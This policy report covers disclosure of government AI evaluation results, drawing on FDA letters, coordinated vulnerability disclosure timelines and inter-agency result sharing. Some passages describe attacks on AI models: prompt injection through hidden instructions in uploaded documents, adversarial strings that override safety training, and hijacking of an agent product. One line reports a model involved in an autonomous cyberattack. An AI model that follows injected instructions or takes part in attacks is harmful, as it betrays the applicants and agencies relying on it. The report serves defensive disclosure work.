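These figures are a good reason not to rely on AI vendors to report their own poor evaluation results. A company's press release can omit the most important finding even if every sentence in it is true.

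In 2010, the FDA's transparency task force proposed publishing the letters, but the FDA didn't act on the proposal after industry objected. The FDA began publishing them in July 2025 under a new commissioner, Marty Makary, and has stopped and restarted since.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | FDA posted more than 200 letters about drugs that it later approved |
| September 2025 | FDA posted 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly |
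| April 2026 | A drug company filed a petition against the practice, and FDA paused it |
| July 2026 | FDA confirmed the pause, then released 16 letters a few days later |
| October 2026 | FDA restated its commitment to openness about these decisions |
| November 2026 | FDA appeared to have paused the releases again |

*FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) noted that most of the letters in the first batch were already public in each drug's approval file, so FDA's main contribution was to put them in one database. The September batch was a bigger change because it included letters about drugs that FDA had not approved. FDA announced that each letter would include the company's name but not trade secrets, confidential commercial information or personal details.

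The FDA argued in July 2025 that companies often misrepresented the reasons for its decisions and, because nobody shared the lessons, repeated each other's mistakes. It is too early to tell whether publishing the letters has helped, because drug development takes years and a company that read one in September 2025 may not have applied for approval yet.

### Redactions and objections

Reporters and companies disagreed about whether FDA had redacted too much or too little. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* described many of the September letters as heavily redacted. In the petition of April 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling complained on behalf of an unnamed company that FDA had redacted too little. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) summarized the firm's research on the 127 letters about unapproved drugs that FDA had posted by then.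 The firm found that FDA had not redacted the substance of the deficiencies in almost half of the letters, and that four included detailed clinical criticism that the firm called highly sensitive.

Both complaints may be accurate, because they could be about different letters. If so, the FDA was redacting inconsistently. When redaction is inconsistent, readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a formula or a safety problem, and companies can't predict what their competitors will learn.

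The petition also objected that at least 36 of the letters revealed applications that had not been made public. FDA's regulations generally prohibit the agency from disclosing these. FDA alone chose the redactions and the publication date, so companies had no chance to object beforehand. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, knew of no company that FDA had asked to check the letters for secrets. Applied Clinical Trials reported that when FDA published its letter to Capricor Therapeutics about a treatment for a muscle disease, the company replied that it had received no warning and that FDA had misinterpreted its data.

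Advance notice is a reasonable request, and the FDA already gives it when someone asks for such records under FOIA. Dickos and Butler doubted the petition's claim that notice would reduce the FDA's work, but accepted that it could help the FDA redact correctly.

The petition's economic argument, that competitors would benefit for free from lessons a company had paid for, is weaker. Competitors would benefit, but fewer patients would then join trials with a flaw that the FDA had already identified. A company that ran an expensive trial can fairly complain about losing its head start, but an AI vendor has less reason to complain when a government agency designed and paid for the test.

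The petition also warned that bad publicity could lead a company to abandon a drug that it could have fixed. Dickos and Butler agree that the letters are one-sided, because the letters list problems and give the company no space to answer. It would help to publish the company's reply next to the letter, as GAO did for the AI developers whose chatbots it tested.

The FDA's legal footing was weak from the start. It introduced the policy by press release, without asking for public comments. Eglovitch's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (2026) reports that the agency later planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. Makary also asked Congress for explicit authority before he left in May. BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) quoted the government's promise of openness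 in July, and the FDA made another in October in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). The second apparent pause, reported in Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026), came about six weeks later.

The device summaries have had a much steadier history. Congress and FDA regulations require them, manufacturers know about them before they apply, and no commissioner has to decide each year whether to keep publishing them.

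The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which reviews drugs for the European Union, has a more established process than FDA for publishing refusals. It usually publishes an assessment report or a plain question-and-answer document when it refuses a drug or a company withdraws one. Companies propose redactions and have to justify them, and EMA makes the final decision. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, describes a paper in which Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues recommend a similar process for FDA. They want a publication deadline, written standards for redaction, and a short neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable. Companies would have to identify each proposed redaction by page and line.

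### Templates, timing and redactions for AI purchases

An agency that buys AI could adopt the outline of the IDx-DR summary almost unchanged. Its summary would give the intended use, the people or files in the test, the error rates with confidence intervals, and the limits. A fixed template lets readers compare products and takes less work than designing a new report each time.

The studies of AI device summaries suggest that an agency's template should have required fields for the numbers and for results by group, with "not measured" as a permitted answer. The FDA lets manufacturers omit information without noting the omission, so readers can't tell whether a result went unreported or nobody ran the test. Having to write "not measured" next to error rates for non-English speakers might well prompt an agency to measure them.

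The agency buying the system should also tie publication to a decision it has to make anyway, as the FDA does when it clears a device. This could be the decision to let staff start using the system. If publication is a separate step, it happens only if somebody finds the time and nobody objects. Officials who know from the beginning that a summary will be published also have less opportunity to wait for a better result.

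Most of the results in FDA's device summaries come from the manufacturers' own studies, which an agency would normally have trouble publishing because of legal protections for confidential information. Manufacturers accept a public summary because they can't sell the device without meeting FDA's requirements. A government buyer has similar leverage before it signs a contract, and it could avoid the same legal problem by requiring a publishable summary of the vendor's own tests as a condition of the sale.

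Redaction should leave the finding readable. If an agency finds that a system misreads 12% of handwritten forms, and the vendor considers the cause a secret, the agency can publish "The system misread 12% of handwritten forms because [redacted]." That sentence is still useful to a caseworker, unlike a fully redacted page headed "Deficiencies". The vendor could have ten working days to mark the words it considers secret and explain why. This wouldn't delay publication, because the agency would be finishing its other preparations at the same time.

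One of the drug companies' main objections matters much less for AI systems that agencies buy. A drug application may be secret, but agencies announce their contracts, so the public usually knows what they have bought. A bidder that tested badly and lost is more like a company with an unapproved drug, so an agency has a better reason to leave out the bidder's name.

### One license for many users

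The FDA authorizes a device for everyone in the country who fits its intended use, but a government buyer wants to know how a system will perform in one office, with that office's staff, files and settings. A buyer can't learn that from an FDA summary, even an accurate one, as the numbers for IDx-DR show.

In the study, 24% of the people had the disease, partly because the researchers deliberately recruited patients at higher risk. The program flagged 238 people, of whom 173 (73%) had the disease. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, the program would catch about 87 of the 100 ill patients in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 94 of the other 900. Only 48% of the flagged patients would have the disease, even though the program is as accurate as before. The clinic would need more specialist appointments per case found than it might expect from the study.

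A fraud detector that an agency tested on suspicious claims would have the same problem if caseworkers ran it on all claims. An office can learn about a weakness from another office's evaluation, but it has to estimate its own numbers. The office that publishes the evaluation can make this easier by giving counts as well as percentages and explaining how it chose the cases.

Medical devices also change less often than chatbots. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA approved a plan for the change in advance. A device's summary can therefore stay accurate for years, whereas a chatbot's measured error rate may no longer apply once the vendor replaces the model. When an agency receives a change report required by GSA's new contract clause, it could mark its summary as out of date and test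 the system again.

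## Coordinated disclosure of security flaws

An FDA summary describes a device as it was when it went on sale. Agencies also need a way to handle dangerous flaws found after people start using a product. Publishing such a flaw immediately may help attackers, but a vendor that expects it to stay secret forever has little reason to fix it quickly.

Software researchers usually handle security flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They report a flaw privately to those who can repair it, then publish it after it is repaired or a set time has passed. The time between the report and publication is called the embargo. An agency could handle weaknesses in the AI it buys similarly, but it would have to allow for failures that are harder to confirm and repair than ordinary software flaws.

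### From discovery to publication

CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since the late 1980s. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains how it handles the reports it accepts. A typical case goes like this:

1. A researcher discovers a flaw and records which version it affects and how to reproduce it.
2. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, either directly or through CERT/CC.
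3. The vendor confirms the flaw by reproducing it.
4. The vendor writes and tests a repair, sometimes with CERT/CC's help. Where possible, they give it privately to other companies that build the same software into their products.
5. The vendor or CERT/CC assigns the flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2023-4969.
6. The vendor and CERT/CC publish a description, and the identifier goes into a public list.

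If the vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC sends a reminder, tries to warn the other affected companies and then publishes anyway. A vendor that disputes the finding can't block publication, but under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the center posts vendors' statements even when they contradict its own assessment.

The identifier comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program and lets a buyer check whether two warnings concern the same flaw. NIST runs a database that adds details to each record, but NIST has fallen far behind. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in May that NIST had marked 29,000 backlogged records as "Not Scheduled". The CVE program went through a contracting crisis in 2025. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan for a role in the program, set in law, for the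 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs civilian cybersecurity for the US government.

### How long an embargo lasts

CERT/CC publishes security flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

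Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gave vendors longer. The team had once let vendors choose the publication date, but according to Project Zero (2019), many repairs then took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore set a 90-day deadline. From 2021, if the vendor released a repair in time, Project Zero waited another 30 days so that users could install it. Otherwise, it normally published the details on day 90. A vendor that committed to a repair within the next 14 days could get extra time, and the team then published the details by day 120.

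AI has made these periods look long. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced on November 13 that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days and then shorten the deadline. Attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its repair almost immediately, so withholding the details after a repair no longer hides much. Two parties are also more likely to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic announced similar changes three days later for the flaws it finds in other people's software.

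| Organization | Earlier period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None announced |
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 after a timely repair | 90 days in total from November 13, 2026, 60 from February 2, 2027, and 30 from January 3, 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others, for reports from January 1, 2027 |

The security company Calif recently found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, with the help of an OpenAI model. Another company, Wiz, found it independently within the same few months, so an attacker might find such a flaw too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how PHP's volunteers led the repair while partners prepared protections for users before the flaw became public.

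Silvanovich reported vendors' reasonable objections to shorter deadlines. An immediate cut would expose users while vendors were still improving their repair processes. Vendors might also repair flaws that had a deadline before more serious ones that didn't, or stop trying if they thought the deadline was impossible. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year. CERT/CC argues that even 45 days can be difficult for a large organization and that a shorter period wouldn't realistically help. That argument is weaker now that AI can help write repairs, although someone still has to test and install them.

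A deadline also has to be enforced. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws it had reported were still unpublished after its 90-day deadline, and gave the affected projects another 30 days.

### What an early notice can safely include

In July 2025 Project Zero began telling the public about a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. The notice would name the vendor and the product and give the dates of the report and the disclosure deadline, but leave out the technical details (Willis, 2025). Companies that depend on the product would then know to expect a repair.

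Project Zero reasoned that knowing that a flaw exists is of little use to an attacker, because all complex software has flaws. But slightly more detail may now be dangerous. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quoted a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the fix was publicly available, although he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. An early notice about an AI product should therefore give the dates and the product's name, and withhold the type of weakness until later.

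### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

The best-known statistical evidence comes from Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang, who studied software flaws from the early 2000s. They estimated that, at any given moment, disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to release one.

Their result, that publicity speeds up repairs, depends on adjusting for differences between flaws. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data that the researchers had released and found that an unadjusted comparison seemed to contradict it. If people who find flaws tend to report the worst ones privately, and vendors repair the worst ones first, private reports will seem to work better in such a comparison even if publicity helps.

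The study measured the effect of publication, while Project Zero has data on the threat of publication on a known date. By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before a fix was available, so vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of them. Techzine reported that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021.

These numbers show that most vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but not how long the same repairs would have taken without one, since every vendor in the figures faced it. Ryan Schoen, who compiled Project Zero's figures, cautioned that vendors may act faster on the team's reports because they know it will publish, according to PortSwigger. That suggests the threat of publication works, but some of the gain may come from putting Project Zero's reports ahead of other people's, which would delay other repairs.

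Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had used. When working attack code was published before a patch, criminals got a head start, and companies didn't hurry to fix the flaw. The sample excludes flaws that nobody attacked, so it can't show how often early publication is harmless. But the analysis supports setting a firm date for publishing a finding while keeping the attack steps private.

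### Reports from outsiders to federal agencies

People who found flaws in government websites used to risk legal trouble for reporting them. In September 2020, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which required each federal civilian agency to publish a policy for accepting such reports. CISA (2020) said it wanted to make reporting easier for the public. OMB issued a memo on the same subject the same day as the directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020).

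An agency's policy must list the systems it covers, the kinds of testing it allows and how to send a report. The agency must also promise not to recommend or pursue legal action, according to HackerOne's summary, *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*. An agency could start with one system but had to cover everything it ran on the public internet within two years. CISA still promotes the approach. In July it published advice on such programs with the NSA and partners in Japan, the UK and the Netherlands, as Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

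The directive could help a member of the public who finds that a benefits chatbot reveals other people's records. But the standard wording suits ordinary software better than AI. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* tells people to stop testing once they have established that a flaw exists. With a chatbot, one bad answer shows that a failure is possible, but the agency would need many more attempts to learn how common it is. Agencies could solve this by allowing a fixed number of repeat attempts on a test copy that contains no real records.

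A June directive sets federal civilian agencies' deadlines for repairing software flaws according to risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws from government and industry and coordinates repairs. It can't order companies to fix anything, and the administration hadn't explained how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown but the program could help organizations decide what to repair first.

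These rules require an agency to accept outsiders' reports of security flaws in its website, but none clearly requires it to tell anyone about a weakness that its own testers find in an AI model it bought.

### When the government keeps a flaw secret

The government doesn't always want a vendor to repair a flaw, because an intelligence agency may prefer to use it to break into a foreign government's computers. Officials decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017.

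An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to the NSA, which handles the paperwork. Other agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to respond. A board with members from intelligence, defense, law enforcement and civilian departments then weighs the value of using the flaw against the risk to people who rely on the product. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. If the government keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

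The public learns little about the outcomes. The government said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate what share it disclosed.

Keeping a flaw secret is less useful if someone else is likely to find it soon. Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, argues in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) that the process must change because people will soon use AI to find many more flaws. A yearly review, for example, seems far too slow when Project Zero expects to give vendors 30 days.

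AI purchases make the conflict of interest sharper. A weakness in a commercial chatbot could help the NSA spy on a foreign official who uses it, while exposing the American agencies that bought it. The process also doesn't cover everything an evaluation might find. Its rules exclude poor configuration, so a finding such as GSA's about Grok in "unguarded configurations" might never reach the board. Nor is the process meant for failures such as a system wrongly rejecting applicants. Agencies shouldn't treat the process as a reason to delay telling a vendor about an ordinary failure.

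### Failures that happen only some of the time

A conventional software flaw can usually be exploited every time under the same conditions, but an AI model may resist an attack nine times and fail on the tenth. A useful report of a flaw in an AI model therefore gives the number of attempts as well as the number of failures.

Confirming a repair also takes more work. If an agency repeats an attack 50 times after a repair without success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. (With no successes in *n* independent attempts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, the agency needs about 300 attempts without a success. Even 1% may be too high, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

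The vendor and the agency could argue for months about whether a flaw with such a low failure rate counts as repaired. Project Zero had this problem even with ordinary software, and often exchanged several messages with a vendor before they agreed. It will still track repairs, but they will no longer determine when it publishes. An agency has an even better reason to set the publication date in advance and report the failure rate before and after the vendor's change.

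### Flaws without a complete repair

Some AI weaknesses may be impossible to remove completely. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers might never fully prevent this. Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed and limit what the model can do if one succeeds.

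Established policies handle a flaw that has no fix in three ways. CERT/CC normally publishes on schedule but may allow more time for a difficult change. Anthropic agrees on a timetable with the vendor when a quick fix isn't possible. Project Zero publishes the details if the vendor says it won't fix the flaw. Such refusals are uncommon. Schoen (2022) counted 14 among 376 flaws from 2019 to 2021.

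By July 2025, Project Zero had extended a deadline in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. It made an exception for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, and allowed 216 days. Like prompt injection, these flaws came from the way the product worked, and companies had to reduce the risk around them. An agency should be similarly strict about extensions, or vendors will describe difficult flaws as unfixable.

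A repaired AI flaw can also come back when the vendor replaces the model or retrains it for an unrelated reason. GSA's new contract clause requires vendors to report changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards, but a vendor may not notice that a change has had this effect. The agency should therefore keep the original test and run it after each significant update.

When a vendor repairs a model on its own servers, attackers have no patch to study, and disclosure doesn't have to wait for users to install one. These advantages disappear if the agency runs its own copy of the model.

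### One flaw in several companies' products

In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues used freely available models to develop strings of text that overrode safety training. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots from OpenAI and Google, though rarely on Anthropic's. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

An agency that finds such a weakness has to decide which other companies to tell. CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products aren't affected. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports with third parties, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower repairs. Under OpenAI's plan for flaws that AI finds in open-source software, the software's maintainers decide who learns first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

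A government buyer shouldn't let the vendor decide who else learns of a flaw, because the vendor may want as few people as possible to know. The buyer can run the test that found the flaw on the other models it uses and tell only the companies whose products fail. That limits the risk of a leak and gives each company a result about its own product.

Disclosure can take much longer than the standard 45 days when several companies are involved. CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of a flaw in graphics chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The flaw, CVE-2023-4969, could let one program recover data that another had left in a chip's memory, including a language model's answers. The work began in September 2023, and the flaw became public about four months later, in January 2024. If CERT/CC had insisted on 45 days, it might have exposed people using chips from the company slowest to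 fix the flaw.

### Repairs before publication by OpenAI and Anthropic

Government testers have already used private reporting for AI. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) and the UK AI Security Institute tested products from OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI said the US center found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. A sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer session by combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report, and the public heard about them only afterwards. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic said the testers' findings had led it to restructure some of its safeguards.

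The quick repair fixed conventional software flaws that made an attack on the AI more damaging. Improving the safeguards took repeated rounds of testing and repair, which is probably more typical of weaknesses in a model itself. Much of the public information comes from the companies, and it doesn't show how many weaknesses remained unfixed. The US center has since signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to *Policy Pulse*.

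### A 90-day timeline for a purchased model

Suppose a benefits agency uses a commercial model to check documents that applicants upload. The agency's testers find that hidden instructions in a document can make the model overlook missing evidence. The attack works in 40 of 200 attempts (20%). All the numbers are invented. The table shows how the agency could handle the flaw.

| Day | Who learns about it | What they receive |
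|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vendor | The full steps, version, settings, test counts and publication date |
| 0 | The agency's security staff, chief AI officer and caseworkers | A warning and a workaround, with the full steps for security staff only |
| 7 | The public | The product's name, the date of the report and the publication date |
| 15 | CISA or another coordinator, if the vendor hasn't replied | The full report |
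| By 45 | Other agencies that use the model | The type of weakness, the failure rate and the workaround |
| By 45 | Makers of other models that fail the same test | The steps that work on their own products |
| By 45 | The agency's inspector general | The whole file |
| By 90 | The public | The type of weakness, the version, failure rates before and after the repair, the workaround and the vendor's reply |

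Caseworkers need the workaround on day 0 because they can use it immediately, for example by checking for missing evidence by hand before approving any claim. Other agencies that use the model in a similar way should hear about the flaw well before day 45, but some will need time to find out whether it affects them. If the agency is the product's only government user, attackers might learn exactly where to look from the notice on day 7, so the notice could leave out the product's name.

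By day 45 the vendor should have confirmed the flaw and proposed a repair. Suppose the repair reduces successful attacks to 4 in 200, or 2%. If each attempt were independent, a fraudster who submitted ten documents would still have about an 18% chance of getting at least one through, compared with 89% before. The agency should publish the failure rates from before and after the repair and keep checking some documents by hand.

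Ninety days should be the longest an agency waits to publish a flaw. If the vendor repairs the model by day 20 and the agency's tests confirm the repair, the agency can warn the other users and publish soon afterwards. Private researchers are moving toward 30 days, so an agency that always waited for 90 would soon be slower than the rest of the field. If attackers are already using the flaw, everyone who can protect themselves needs a warning at once. Project Zero and Anthropic both use a seven-day deadline in that situation.

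If no repair exists by day 90, the agency should still publish the type of weakness, the failure rate and the workaround, but withhold the steps. It should also announce whether it will keep using the model with extra checks, restrict it to less important work, or stop using it. One extension of 30 days would be reasonable if the vendor is testing a repair and the agency explains the delay publicly. After that, the agency could review every 90 days whether it still needs to withhold the steps.

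Publishing an unrepaired weakness may attract attackers, and sometimes even naming the type of weakness would reveal how to carry out the attack. In that case, the agency can publish only the failure rate and the workaround. But if it can neither repair the flaw nor protect applicants from it, it has a stronger reason to turn the system off than to keep the result secret.

Many failures, such as misreading handwritten forms, don't need an embargo, because attackers can do little with the error rate. The agency can publish these results as soon as it has checked them.

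## Sharing test results between agencies

An agency that finds a weakness in an AI product needs a way to warn other government users. US agencies have several channels for sharing what they learn about AI purchases, but most carry contract terms, test methods or security documents, not test results. State and local governments can't use most of these channels.

### What a shared result is worth

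Suppose ten agencies plan to buy the same system for reading documents, and a thorough test costs $200,000. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If every agency runs its own test, they spend $2 million in total. If only the first agency runs the full test and spends another $20,000 on a careful write-up, and the other nine each spend $50,000 to check the result on their own documents, the total falls to $670,000.

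An agency that writes up its test results pays for the work, but the savings go to the other agencies that use them. An honest account of a failed purchase may also embarrass the agency's managers or annoy a vendor they still depend on. Officials therefore have little reason to produce a write-up unless someone requires it.

Sharing can also reveal failures that are too rare for one agency to notice. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 500 conversations, and ten agencies each test 300 conversations. Each agency has about a 55% chance of seeing no failures, and one that sees a single failure may dismiss it as a fluke. Together, the agencies test 3,000 conversations and can expect about six failures, which would be hard to dismiss. They can combine their results only if they tested the same version in similar settings and agreed on what counts as a failure.

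### GAO's review of 13 purchases

In April 2026, GAO published a review of 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, DHS, VA and GSA, based on 44 contracts and agreements and interviews with officials. None of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to record lessons from AI purchases, and officials said this was why they didn't do so systematically. They also said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

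One of the purchases was the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine, which VA paid a company to develop. It searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking so that VA could alert crisis responders. VA retired the tool in January 2023, before it went into regular use. Officials told GAO that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. But they had not documented any lessons, even though VA has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Their brief explanation leaves out details that staff on those projects would want to know: which tools VA compared with SoKat, how many veterans at risk each one found, and how often each raised a false alarm.

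The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), bought a system that identifies damaged buildings in aerial images after a disaster. Staff found that the model did not reliably distinguish types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of what they said. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, so disaster staff elsewhere in the country could have relied on the system without knowing its weaknesses. DHS reported in February 2026 that FEMA had retired the tool. A state considering the same vendor would want to know whether FEMA did so because of the errors with dwelling types.

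Sometimes an agency has no result to share. FEMA bought another tool, which helped communities write plans for reducing disaster risk, through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. Under the existing contract's terms, FEMA could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how often agencies lose useful results. Its finding about policies is more general, because GAO checked the rules that apply across each agency. All four agencies agreed to require staff to collect lessons and submit them to a shared repository, and DHS planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

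The new policies may still not lead agencies to share many test results. GAO's recommendations refer to lessons learned, "including best practices involving contract clauses", so an agency could follow them by submitting only a well-written clause. Officials can also decide which lessons are worth sharing. Asking for the test report itself would give them less discretion.

### What federal channels pass on

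The table compares five ways in which a federal agency can learn from another's purchase.

| Channel | What it passes on | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's repository of AI purchasing resources | Mainly contract clauses, prices and advice | Executive branch agencies |
| USAi, GSA's shared AI platform | Standard tests that agencies can run on several models | Federal agencies that use the platform |
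| The agreement between GSA and NIST | Test methods, guidelines and checklists | Federal agencies, and anyone else if NIST publishes them |
| FedRAMP, the federal program for reviewing the security of cloud services | Security assessments | Federal agencies, while the public can see which services have passed |
| Contractor performance records | Ratings of how well a company carried out a contract | Federal purchasing staff and the company itself |

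*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the memo known as M-25-22, gave GSA 200 days, or until October 2025, to build a website where agencies could share knowledge about buying AI. Under the memo, agencies "should" contribute material such as standard contract clauses and negotiated prices. The memo mentions testing only as a subject for contract clauses, so an agency could contribute regularly without sharing test results such as error rates.

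The memo bars contract terms that stop agencies from "internally disclosing" how a vendor tests its product or what the tests found, but it doesn't define "internally". If the word means only within the agency that signed the contract, a vendor could still forbid that agency from warning another. OMB could settle this by adding that an agency may share the results with any other government body.

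M-25-22 also requires agencies to evaluate AI with data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles the data in real use. This makes the results more reliable, but realistic data may include real people's records, which makes the test harder to share. The agency can usually share the scores and a description of the cases, but another agency that wanted to repeat the test would have to build a similar dataset from its own files.

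GSA launched USAi in August 2025 so that agencies could test AI "without duplicating resources", according to its announcement. FedScoop reports that GSA checks each model for harmful output such as hate speech, measures how well it answers questions, and red-teams it before offering it on the platform. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes a console where agencies can run standard tests, compare models' answers side by side and export the results for auditors.

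GSA also asks users to rate the answers they get and ranks the models by those ratings, as FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like ‘code development’ between agencies* reported. The ratings can show which model people prefer for questions about purchasing or buildings. They are a poor measure of accuracy, because someone who doesn't know the right answer may rate a confidently worded mistake highly.

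More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). USAi's tests therefore reach far more buyers than a single agency's report would. But GSA describes sharing lessons between those agencies only as a possibility, "should the tenant agencies demand" it. A benefits office that found a fault in its own setup would still need another way to tell the other agencies.

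USAi was free until GSA introduced a platform fee and usage charges, as *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported in September. Someone has to pay for the testing, but a fee could discourage small agencies from using USAi, and they are the least able to run their own tests. GSA could avoid this by giving every agency the test results and charging only for use of the models.

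Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said agencies had been "solving the same problems over and over" in different ways. FedScoop quoted him as saying GSA handles the purchasing and testing so that teams "can just rapidly turn the key". Relying on GSA's testing is reasonable for drafting emails but could be dangerous for deciding benefit claims, because GSA doesn't test each agency's own setup.

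In March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had already tested companies' models for security flaws. GSA says the center will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. In *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), NIST promised guidelines for tests before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

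Agencies can share findings more easily if they also share testing methods. If one agency counts a partly correct answer as a success and another counts it as a failure, their scores for the same model will differ even if the model behaves identically. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined universal tests for AI don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex.

The center, now called CAISSI, has a separate partnership with the company Scale. In October the partnership produced DualChem, a benchmark that should help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A public health laboratory might need that test, but it would not help an agency check whether a model misreads pay slips.

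The federal government already routinely reuses security assessments of cloud services. Before an agency runs a cloud service, one of its officials must authorize it as secure enough. Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor examines the service, and other agencies can rely on that assessment instead of repeating it. By law they presume that the assessment is adequate, although each agency still decides for itself whether to authorize the service. Agencies can reuse assessments because FedRAMP has a standard list of security requirements, so they all know what the assessor checked.

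AI testing could borrow FedRAMP's standard format and its presumption in favor of reuse. But, like the Pentagon's clearance of Grok, a FedRAMP authorization concerns security and doesn't show how a model behaves. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that agencies received the new GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorization. The agencies received them weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous cyberattack.

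**Contractor performance records.** Federal agencies rate companies' work on larger contracts, using measures such as quality, cost and punctuality. Companies can comment on their ratings, and purchasing staff at other agencies can read the ratings and comments when choosing between bidders. The public generally can't see the ratings.

These records are useful because officials read them just before they award a contract. But they rate the company's work under the contract, not a particular model. A vendor could deliver on time, answer every email and earn a good rating for a system that wrongly rejects 8% of applicants. Small purchases are generally exempt, so an agency that gets a chatbot for almost nothing may never write a rating.

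### State and local buyers

States run many of the programs in which AI could affect people's benefits, and most American police officers work for local governments. State and local governments can't read the GSA repository, and USAi is for federal agencies.

Federal agencies may fail to secure the right to share an AI system's outputs with state partners. FEMA officials told GAO that they couldn't give states the outputs of a damage model because the agency had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. The officials thought such sharing would be important for disaster recovery as AI takes on a larger role.

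State and local officials set up the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and it now has more than 600 member organizations. It asks vendors to fill in an AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on matters such as a product's purpose, training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies use the form, and the coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed FactSheets.

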